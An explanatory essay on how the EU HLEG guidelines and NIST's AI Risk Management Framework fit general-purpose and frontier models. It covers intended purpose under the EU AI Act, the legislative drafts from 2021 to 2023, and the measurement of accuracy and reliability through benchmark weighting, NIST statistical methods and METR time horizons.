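# How well trustworthy AI frameworks fit general-purpose and frontier models

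## The two lists of trustworthy properties and the systems they were written for

Governments, standards bodies and companies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. Since about 2019, official definitions have mostly been lists of properties, such as accuracy, fairness, privacy and transparency, and a system counts as trustworthy when it has all of them. This approach suits software with one job, such as flagging suspicious card payments or scoring loan applications. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do many jobs for many groups of users, and how well the lists fit them is an open question.

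Two lists serve as the main examples, one European and one American.

### The European list

The older list comes from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (the HLEG guidelines), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG). The European Commission appointed the group's 52 members from universities, business and civil society. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

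In the group's account trustworthy AI has three components. It is lawful, meaning that it respects all applicable laws and regulations; ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and in its social environment. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for responsible AI, explains why the group did not stop at the law: legislation can lag behind technology or fall out of step with ethical norms, and a system with a good purpose can still do unintentional harm. The group made no recommendations on law. It spelled out the ethical and robust components in seven requirements:

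- Human agency and oversight: AI systems should help people make informed decisions, and people should be able to oversee them.
- Technical robustness and safety: systems should be resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: developers should respect privacy, look after the quality and integrity of data, and control who has access to it.
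- Transparency: the data, the system and the business model should be open to view, people should know that they are dealing with an AI system, and explanations of its decisions should suit the person who receives them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: systems should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to everyone, regardless of disability, and developers should involve the people concerned.
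- Societal and environmental well-being: systems should benefit all human beings, future generations included, and be environmentally sustainable.
- Accountability: someone should answer for the system and its outcomes, auditors should be able to assess it, and people whom it harms should have redress.

In July 2020, after a pilot phase, the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. EU legislators later referred to the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles" in a recital of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles (*Recital 27*, online copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

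### The American list

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) dates from January 2023. Its publisher is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and its use is voluntary. One part describes what makes an AI system trustworthy. The other sets out four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) by which an organisation deals with AI risks in practice. The definitions of the seven characteristics stand in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the third section of the framework:

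- Valid and reliable: objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing without failure. Accuracy and robustness belong here.
- Safe: under defined conditions the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: the system withstands attacks and unexpected adverse events, and its protections prevent unauthorised access and use.
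- Accountable and transparent: people who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs, without which nobody can be held to account.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn by what mechanism the system works and what its output means, given the purpose of its design.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects human autonomy, identity and dignity, through values such as anonymity, confidentiality and control.
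- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation deals with harmful bias and discrimination, whether the source is society and its institutions, the data and algorithms, or human judgement.

NIST does not give its seven characteristics equal weight. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, and accountability and transparency as bearing on all the rest. NIST is also less strict than the European HLEG, whose requirements are conditions that a system should meet to be deemed trustworthy. NIST treats trustworthiness as a matter of degree, "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and says that all seven apply in few settings.

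Most of the content is common to both lists, though the headings fall in different places.

| Subject | HLEG guidelines | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, robustness, safety, security | One requirement | Three characteristics |
| Privacy | Named, together with data governance | Named |
| Fairness | Named, with accessibility and the involvement of those concerned | Named, with three sources of bias |
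| Transparency and accountability | Two requirements | One characteristic |
| Explanation | Part of transparency | Named |
| Human agency and oversight | Named | Not named; human intervention comes up under validity and safety |
| Society and environment | Named | Not named; safety includes danger to the environment |

The row on human oversight shows a difference in substance as well as in headings. NIST treats the ability to shut a system down, modify it or have a person intervene when it deviates from what its operators expect as one of several practical ways to make the system safe. The European group makes oversight a requirement in its own right, so a system that nobody can effectively oversee fails that requirement however well it performs.

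### Definitions that assume a known use

NIST took several of its definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its definition of validation comes from ISO 9000, which defines quality management terms. There, validation means confirming with objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled", so a developer who cannot name the use cannot validate the system. The definitions of safety and reliability come from an ISO technical specification on trustworthiness. Safety covers only what happens "under defined conditions", and reliability means performing as required for a given time and under given conditions.

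The parts that NIST wrote in its own words also assume that a system has a defined use. Accuracy tests should use data that represent the conditions of expected use. Interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's "designed functional purposes". Transparency includes the intended use cases, and standards of fairness may vary with the application.

NIST does address unexpected uses in two passages. It says robustness should cover uses that nobody initially anticipated, and resilience must deal with unexpected or adversarial use, including misuse. But its advice for an unexpected setting, to keep potential harm to people low, treats that setting as an exception. The advice presupposes that the organisation knows the normal setting and has tested the system there.

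The evidence that the HLEG guidelines assume an intended use is weaker. The Commission's summary of the seven requirements has no clause about intended use, but it includes explaining decisions to "the stakeholder concerned" and involving relevant stakeholders throughout the system's life. To do either, a developer needs some idea of what the system decides and about whom.

### A CV-screening classifier

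A hypothetical firm that hires junior accountants wants software to sort the applications. It has trained a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a few classes, on old applications that its recruiters had already judged. The classifier marks each CV "shortlist" or "reject".

The first property is validity. The classifier's intended use is to shortlist applicants for junior accounting posts at this firm. For evidence, the firm tests it on 1,000 old applications that were not used in training, 200 of which its recruiters had found suitable. The classifier shortlists 220 applicants, of whom 160 are suitable and 60 are not. It is therefore right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 90%. It misses 40 of the 200 suitable applicants (a false negative rate of 20%) and shortlists 60 of the 800 unsuitable ones (a false positive rate of 7.5%). ISO defines accuracy as closeness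 to true values "or the values accepted as being true". Here the recruiters' verdicts are the accepted values, because nobody knows which applicants would have made good accountants.

To check reliability, the firm repeats the test every few months on fresh applications of the same kind. If an applicant has a foreign degree that never occurred in the training data, a robust system passes the CV to a recruiter instead of rejecting it. The security threats are familiar too. An applicant may use white text to hide keywords from the job advertisement in a CV, somebody may tamper with the training labels, or a thief may copy the files.

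To check fairness, the firm splits its test set by sex. Suppose that 600 of the applicants are men, 120 of them suitable, and 400 are women, 80 of them suitable. The classifier misses 18 of the suitable men and 22 of the suitable women, so its false negative rates are 15% and 27.5%. The firm can look for the cause, perhaps a penalty for career breaks, and retrain the classifier. Equal rates would still not prove the system fair. If the recruiters undervalued women in the past, the verdicts used to test the classifier contain the same bias. NIST notes more generally that mitigating a system's harmful biases does not necessarily make it fair.

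Privacy conflicts with this test. CVs contain names, addresses, and dates that reveal a person's age, and the firm ought to remove whatever the job does not require. But if it deletes every record of sex, it can no longer calculate the 15% and the 27.5%. NIST acknowledges that there are usually trade-offs between characteristics and that how to resolve them depends on the values at stake in each context.

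NIST separates transparency, explainability and interpretability by the question that each helps to answer, and the three are easy to tell apart in the case of a rejected job applicant. Transparency helps to answer what happened, and the log shows that the software screened the CV on a certain date and rejected it. Explainability helps to answer how the decision was made, which was by a classifier that adds up weighted features such as qualifications and years of experience. Interpretability helps to answer why, which is that this CV showed no accounting qualification. Accountability then requires a manager who answers for the result and a way for the applicant to have a person review the decision.

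Human oversight, from the European list, can take three forms named by the expert group. With human-in-the-loop oversight, a recruiter confirms every rejection. With human-on-the-loop oversight, a recruiter watches the figures and steps in when they look wrong. With human-in-command oversight, a director decides whether the firm should use the classifier at all.

Two properties fit less well. Safety in the ISO sense is barely relevant, since a wrong rejection doesn't endanger anyone's life, health or property. Societal well-being is relevant, but the firm cannot measure it from its own data. If many employers bought the same product, a single quirk in it could keep the same person out of a whole profession. ALLAI worries about this kind of concentration, in which fewer and fewer machines inform more and more decisions, though it is writing about larger models.

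Even so, the lists work well for this system, though they do not settle every dispute. For nearly every property, the firm knows what to measure, on which people, and whom to ask when the result looks bad. It knows these things only because it fixed the task in advance.

### General-purpose models

Suppose the firm drops the classifier, and a recruiter pastes the CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best twenty. The use is the same, but the chatbot runs on a general-purpose AI model. The EU AI Act defines this as a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The company that trained the model did not train it to shortlist accountants, and may never learn that anyone uses it that way.

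The model is the trained component, and the system is the product around it that people use, in this case a chatbot with a text box, standing instructions from its operator, content filters and stored conversations. The Act defines an AI system but has no general definition of an AI model. ALLAI notes a partial explanation in one of the recitals, under which models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The same model can be used in a chatbot, a programming tool and a hospital's letter-writing software. If a product can itself serve a variety of purposes, as a chatbot can, the Act calls it a general-purpose AI system.

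A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic belong in this class. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites both for advances in coding, tool use and tasks with many steps. Many general-purpose models are far less capable, including small ones that can translate, summarise and chat on a laptop. The nearest legal term is "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ALLAI objects that the definition gives no reference date, so the threshold moves with every new release. This makes the legal test awkward, though the everyday meaning of "frontier" shifts in the same way.

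ALLAI also separates capability, which is how well a model does a given task, from generality, which is how far its competence stretches across tasks and settings, including ones its developers did not foresee. Generality makes the property lists hard to apply, even to a mediocre model, because the developer cannot assemble the equivalent of the 1,000 old applications for every use people might make of it. The lists would be easy to apply to a very capable program that only plays chess.

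Even so, researchers still use the vocabulary. Pu and colleagues study AI systems that revise their own components and even the procedures by which they improve, which are about as different from a CV classifier as any in current research. They start from NIST's properties (reliability, safety, security, fairness, privacy, transparency) and add their own requirements, including controllability, which means that authorised people can understand, trace and correct the changes. This makes human oversight a named requirement again, though the AI RMF does not list it as a characteristic. NIST has issued a companion profile for generative AI and is revising the framework.

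The recruiter with the chatbot can still do some of what the lists require. She can tell applicants about the software, keep a record, read the rejected CVs herself and rerun the test on the 1,000 old applications. But if the chatbot missed suitable women nearly twice as often as suitable men, she could not retrain the model or inspect the data behind it. ALLAI sees the same difficulty in the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which depend on the provider's stated purpose for its system. The companies that build or use the finished product have the duty to comply, but often only whoever trained the model can meet technical requirements such as data quality and accuracy.

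## Intended purpose, and why a general-purpose model lacks one

In EU law, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider states for it. Lawmakers took the term from product-safety law, where it causes few problems because a manufacturer usually knows what its product is for.

### From product safety to the AI Act

Under EU product-safety law, the requirements a manufacturer must meet before selling a product depend on its intended use. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that drain or reinforce ground. Manufacturers must follow one European standard (EN 15382) for fabric meant for roads and another (EN 13361) for fabric meant for dams. Some laws even define quality by purpose. The EU regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, such as laboratory blood tests, defines a device's performance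 as its ability to achieve the purpose the manufacturer claims for it. Consumer law similarly requires products to be fit for their purpose. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because the seller had sold it for competitions that required a smaller animal.

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. The evidence is what the provider has written in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), intended purpose affects both whether a system is high-risk and whether it meets the requirements. The draft was published for comment on 19 May 2026 and is not binding.

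### What depends on the purpose

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already requires to undergo outside assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and migration. A classifier sold for shortlisting job applicants by their CVs is therefore high-risk, but one sold for filtering spam is not, even if it uses the same technique.

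A system's intended purpose also determines how it is tested. A recruitment tool, for example, may need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs. In the drafts that Boine and Rolnick analysed, the provider had to test the system against measures and thresholds suited to its purpose, but did not need to test beyond that purpose. The data also had to suit the people the system would assess.

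Finally, the intended purpose helps divide duties between companies. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, has most of them, while the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, has fewer. But under Article 25(1), a deployer can take on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

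The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### The mismatch argument

ChatGPT appeared while the EU institutions were still working on the Act, and critics soon argued that a law built on intended purpose could not deal with it. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, made the case in February 2023, and Boine and Rolnick later the same year. Both papers speak mainly of general-purpose systems, a term that then covered the models as well. Put together, their argument runs:

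- The Act's main duties depend on the purpose that a provider sets for its system.
- The provider of a general-purpose model sets no such purpose.
- So the duties arrive too late, or fall on every provider, or lapse when the provider disclaims risky uses in the instructions.

The claim about the Act's duties accurately describes the high-risk rules. The claim that a general-purpose model has no purpose needs more support, since its developer trains it for something. Boine and Rolnick point to uses that developers did not plan. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 to play chess, but the model could play, though badly, probably because its training text described games. Researchers also used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Helberger and Diakopoulos add that the professional user decides what such a system is for. A tester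 could not work out which accuracy threshold to apply or which people to test on from a purpose as broad as "being useful for many things."

A geotextile manufacturer also serves several uses, and follows a standard for each. Boine and Rolnick give two reasons why the developer of a general-purpose model cannot do the same. Each use would need its own methods and data from the start, which defeats the point of building one model, and there are too many possible uses. The second reason is better, because a developer can train a finished model further for hiring or credit scoring, but not for everything its customers might think of. Timing is also a difficulty, because risk management under the Act begins with design and so assumes that the developer knows the purpose before building the system, but the uses of a general-purpose model come afterwards.

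Which of the three bad outcomes occurs depends on how the law handles the missing purpose. Helberger and Diakopoulos think it is too late for duties to start only when somebody uses the model in a high-risk area, because any bias or privacy violation in the model will spread into a great many applications. The typical user of a high-risk system is a school, an emergency service or another local public body, and Boine and Rolnick doubt that such bodies have the resources to adapt a model to the rules. These bodies are more likely to ignore the rules or do without the technology.

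If a system counts as high-risk whenever somebody could use it in a high-risk area, all general-purpose providers must meet the full duties, and Helberger and Diakopoulos see a serious danger of over-regulation. One draft let providers avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses in their instructions. Helberger and Diakopoulos argue that a provider's incentive to make the system safe from the outset is then "potentially close to zero".

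### Placing the duties on whoever chooses the use

A defender of the Act can argue that even if the model has no purpose, the finished application always does. Once the recruiter decides to rank CVs with a chatbot, there is a use, a group of people affected and a stock of past job applications to test on. Article 25(1) works on this principle. The final Act also partly answers the complaint about missing information by requiring providers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers the information they need, though the recruiter's firm still cannot retrain the model.

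A firm may take on a provider's duties without noticing. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb". Suppose Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, and a firm's employee does so anyway. The employee has arguably changed the system's purpose, and the firm might now be the provider of a high-risk system. The fine for neglecting a provider's duties is up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Having a person make the final decision might not help, because the system's actual influence on that decision matters under the Commission's draft (Legal 500, *AI In HR*, 2026).

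Some harms also arise without any high-risk use. Boine and Rolnick cite a false claim by ChatGPT that a US radio host had embezzled money. No employer, bank or court had to rely on the claim for it to be defamatory, so duties that apply only to listed high-risk uses would not have covered it.

### Foreseeable misuse

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the AI Act's concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not extend a chatbot's intended purpose to whatever people predictably do with it, because such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Since the intended purpose determines the risk class, misuse by itself cannot make a system high-risk.

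Misuse depends on an intended purpose. Using a CV classifier to choose tenants is misuse because the vendor sold it for hiring. When a provider offers a chatbot for any task, the provider alone decides what counts as misuse.

Another part of the draft also relies on foreseeability. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where the system is capable of them and they are reasonably foreseeable. The system is then high-risk. This answers the claim that a general-purpose system has no purpose, since in law it would have every purpose its provider has not ruled out. But it leads to the outcome that Helberger and Diakopoulos feared, in which full duties apply to a whole class of products. No provider can properly test a system for hiring, asylum and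 exam marking all at once. The obvious way for a provider to avoid these duties is to exclude the high-risk uses.

### Usage policies as a substitute for purpose

Many providers already restrict uses through usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a product. In early 2023 OpenAI had its own list of greater-risk uses, including healthcare, therapy, finance and news, and imposed extra obligations on customers in those fields. The provider of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibited uses including defamation, harassment and medical advice. Helberger and Diakopoulos find such rules useful but object to letting private contracts define lawful use. The provider knows more than its customers, often has more bargaining power, and has a reason to limit its liability at their expense.

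The legal effect of these policies is uncertain. Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance, also in CEE Legal Matters, argues that a provider can distinguish between designing a system for a high-risk use and merely not preventing that use. Regulators might reply that a policy which expressly permits the use makes it part of the system's purpose. As a precaution, some providers have banned high-risk uses in their licences. Under the Commission's draft, however, a ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the use. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

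Some cases remain unclear. For example, if OpenAI prohibited CV screening with ChatGPT for everyone except a few high-value clients, all of ChatGPT might be high-risk, or only the version those clients use. CEE Legal Matters found no official guidance on this.

A usage policy can help settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. It is less useful for testing, because a list of forbidden uses does not define an intended one. If a provider bars its chatbot from hiring, credit scoring and asylum decisions, the permitted uses are still unlimited, and a tester does not know which people and conditions to test. The Commission's test also concerns how the provider describes the system, so a provider could pass it without changing the model.

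### Limiting the purpose in training

A more radical reply is to require a purpose before a model can be trained. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, preprint, January 2024) starts from data protection law, under which an organisation may collect personal data only for specified purposes. A trained model may contain no personal data, in which case the rule does not cover what happens to it.

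One proposal gives the example of a hospital research group that trains a model on patients' voice recordings to predict depression and other psychiatric conditions. An insurance company acquires the model and applies it to callers on its telephone hotline. Under the proposal, a model could be trained, used or passed on only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected, so the insurer's use would be illegal. If a model lent itself to high-risk reuse, its developer would have to register it with a public authority. The authority could prohibit open publication and require the developer to offer access through its own service instead.

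Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also distrust purposes that providers set themselves, since a provider could name a harmless one to stay out of the high-risk class. They want a supervisory authority to have a say in the purpose, based on the system's potential uses.

On this view, a model lacks a purpose because its developer chose not to give it one, and the law could forbid that choice. The rule suits the hospital's model well, because the patients gave their recordings for a known reason. It is hard to see how the developer of a large language model could comply. Helberger and Diakopoulos put ChatGPT's training data at 300 billion words from all over the internet, written by people with many different purposes. The developer would have to prove the original purpose of each dataset, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves say that the individual steps of data processing behind GPT-3 can no longer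 be traced. Strict enforcement would come close to banning general-purpose models, although the rule's proposers present it as a way to make open publication of models acceptable.

### The drafts from 2021 to 2023

EU legislators tried several of these ideas between 2021 and 2023. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI and did not mention general-purpose models, though OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, warned of the gap in a public consultation that August (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

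In November 2021, under its Slovenian presidency, the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, wrote in a draft that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling one would therefore trigger no duties, and whoever used it in a high-risk context would become the provider. The Council agreed with the critics that these systems lack an intended purpose, but treated this as grounds for an exemption.

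The French presidency reversed this in May 2022. Providers would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management and data governance, if customers might use their systems in high-risk contexts. They could avoid this by explicitly excluding such uses in the instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to do so, since the list of high-risk uses was short and specific.

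In November 2022 the Council reached a compromise under which some high-risk duties would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had worked out how, based on a consultation and an impact assessment. According to Boine and Rolnick, OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

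When the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, it proposed separate duties for "foundation models", which it defined by their broad training data, general output and adaptability, without mentioning an intended purpose. Developers would have had to ensure that the model itself had appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct a model), safety and cybersecurity. Boine and Rolnick thought this was an improvement, but that parts of it were unachievable, because nobody could make such a model predictable, and because performance and safety depend on the context of use. Without an intended purpose, it was unclear what level would count as appropriate.

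The institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour negotiating session. General-purpose AI was among the most controversial subjects, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The final text replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". Providers of these models must draw up technical documentation, inform downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers have lighter duties, and providers of models with systemic risk have additional ones. None of the four general duties sets a level of accuracy, robustness or fairness. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

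### Uuk's reply that the Act adapted

In July 2026 Uuk used this history to dispute the common story that ChatGPT broke the AI Act. He is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the rules he defends. He concedes that the original proposal had a gap, but points out that critics found it more than a year before ChatGPT. The legislators then wrote separate rules for models and created the AI Office, an enforcement body within the Commission that now has more than 125 staff. They left the details to a code of practice, so expectations can change without a new law.

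The final rules for models largely support his view. Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted a separate category for general-purpose AI and a requirement that providers of very large models monitor systemic risks, and the Act contains a version of both. They also wanted official scrutiny of contract terms and instructions. The closest equivalent is the Commission's non-binding draft on how providers describe their systems.

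Uuk leaves open whether the adaptation was enough, since the Commission could enforce the rules for models only from 2 August 2026. By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The mismatch argument still applies to products built on these models. OpenAI's duties for the model behind ChatGPT are the same whatever people use it for. But if the Commission keeps to its draft, OpenAI's description of ChatGPT will largely determine whether the product is high-risk.

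## Accuracy and robustness without a fixed task

Both property lists include accuracy and robustness, and measuring either requires a set of test cases. The CV classifier's job determined which cases to use, but a general-purpose model has no such job, so the tester has to choose them.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

Accuracy is a system's average success rate over the tasks it faces. Suppose that these tasks fall into n types. Let w₁ be the share of tasks that belong to the first type, a₁ the system's success rate on that type, and so on. Then

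accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. The success rates depend on the system, but the weights depend on where and by whom it is used.

The CV classifier's 90% accuracy is also a weighted sum. A fifth of the 1,000 old applications came from suitable people. The classifier judged 80% of those correctly and 92.5% of the rest, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 92.5 = 90. If half the applicants were suitable, its accuracy would be only about 86%. The firm rarely has to think about this, because it knows roughly who applies for its jobs.

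For a general-purpose model, nobody can determine how much weight each task should get in an overall accuracy score. Suppose model A answers 90% of coding questions and 60% of medical questions correctly, while model B answers 75% and 80%.

| Mix of questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% medical | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 | 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 80 = 76 |
| 20% coding, 80% medical | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66 | 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 80 = 79 |

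A software company should pick model A and a clinic should pick model B. The two models tie when about 57% of the questions are about coding. Which model is more accurate depends on the mix of questions, unless one does better on every type of task. Even then, the mix affects whether a model reaches a required level of accuracy. If the law required 75% accuracy, model A would pass at the software company and fail at the clinic.

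Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the problem, because a plain average weights every benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a marking rule) equally. With one coding benchmark and one medical benchmark, A averages 75 and B 77.5. If someone splits the coding benchmark into two equally hard halves and counts each as a benchmark, A averages 80 and B about 77, so the ranking flips although neither model has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines average scores from many benchmarks in one statistical model, and its method has the same weakness, because splitting a benchmark essentially doubles its weight.

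Success rates differ widely between real tasks, even within one profession. OpenAI estimates that its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) complete 46% of the research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that serves a finished model to users. These estimates cover work at OpenAI's own laboratory. A laboratory with more monitoring and less software to write could report a much higher overall figure for the same agents.

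The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents vary with the tasks sampled, the mix of difficulty, and who or what does the marking. It recommends checking whether an apparent difference between two agents is really an interaction between agents and tasks, as it is with models A and B.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Evaluators often fail to specify which of two kinds of accuracy a benchmark score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set.

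The difference matters most for uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 benchmark questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because it might have scored higher or lower on another 200 questions of the same kind. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. A second model that answers 166 correctly is better on these 200 questions, but its six extra correct answers may only reflect which questions the benchmark happened to include.

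Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three common benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* summarises the results and says that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It recommends a statistical model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. This gives narrower margins of error than the usual methods but requires more assumptions about the data.

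On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty for language models. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either way, a tester who tries to imitate real use by balancing easy and hard questions cannot rely on human judgments of difficulty.

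The wider population for a claim about accuracy on science questions is more science questions, but for a claim about a general-purpose model as a whole, it would have to be all the requests people will make of the model, in the proportions in which they will make them. No developer can sample that population before release, because the requests do not exist yet, they depend on products that other companies will build, and people ask for different things as models improve. After release, a company can sample its own chatbot's logs, but it learns little from them about a hospital's letter-writing software that runs on the same model. Weighting requests by frequency may also be wrong, since a mistake in a drug dose matters more than a mistake in a poem. The methods in AI 800-3 measure how much a result depends on which questions happened to be drawn from a pool, but evaluators still have to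 choose the pool.

Other official guidance leaves this choice to the evaluator. A companion document, AI 800-2, sets out practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, starting with defining objectives. NIST invited comments on the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and acknowledged that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from nine countries and the EU, published advice for independent testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises evaluators to define in advance the specific ability they want to measure (the "measurement construct"), such as answering graduate-level science questions, and then to justify the claim that the benchmark measures it.

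Without a fixed task, the evaluator validates a test by showing that it measures a named ability, rather than validating the system for its intended use. The result covers only that ability, so a suite that tests many properties needs a separate justification for each.

### Reliability and METR's time horizons

An average success rate does not show whether a system is reliable in the ISO sense, which requires it to perform without failure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the non-profit evaluation group METR, tracks leading models at explicit levels of reliability. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which METR predicts it will succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the model runs.

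Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR runs each model about eight times on every task in its suite and times people doing the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50% or 80%.

METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These late-2025 figures come from METR's original task suite, and newer models do better. Requiring success in 80% of attempts instead of 50% makes the manageable task more than ten times shorter. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, a 90% requirement would leave tasks of about seven minutes, though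 this extrapolation is rough.

The ranking of models can also depend on the success level. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes, below Opus 4.5's 289, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer than Opus 4.5's. A user who can check the work and try again may prefer Opus 4.5, while one who needs the first attempt to succeed may prefer Codex-Max, at least for short tasks. The NIST definition leaves the required level open because the people responsible for a system with a known use can set one.

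Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, and its estimates for the same models changed. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes and that of GPT-5 from 138 to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR concluded that the revision showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks over which it wants to measure performance. All the tasks in the original suite were about software or research, a limitation that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges, so the horizons are not evidence about how long a legal or medical task a model can handle.

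Two models with the same accuracy on the same tasks can differ in reliability. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks five times. The first solves the same 70 tasks every time and always fails the other 30, while the second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but the second will solve only about 17 of the tasks on all five attempts. Users can learn which 30 tasks to keep from the first model, but they can't do this with the second because it may fail on any task.

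NIST found a milder version of this. Language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Results for any one question were more consistent on the table problems than on the logical arguments, and more of the variation was between questions.

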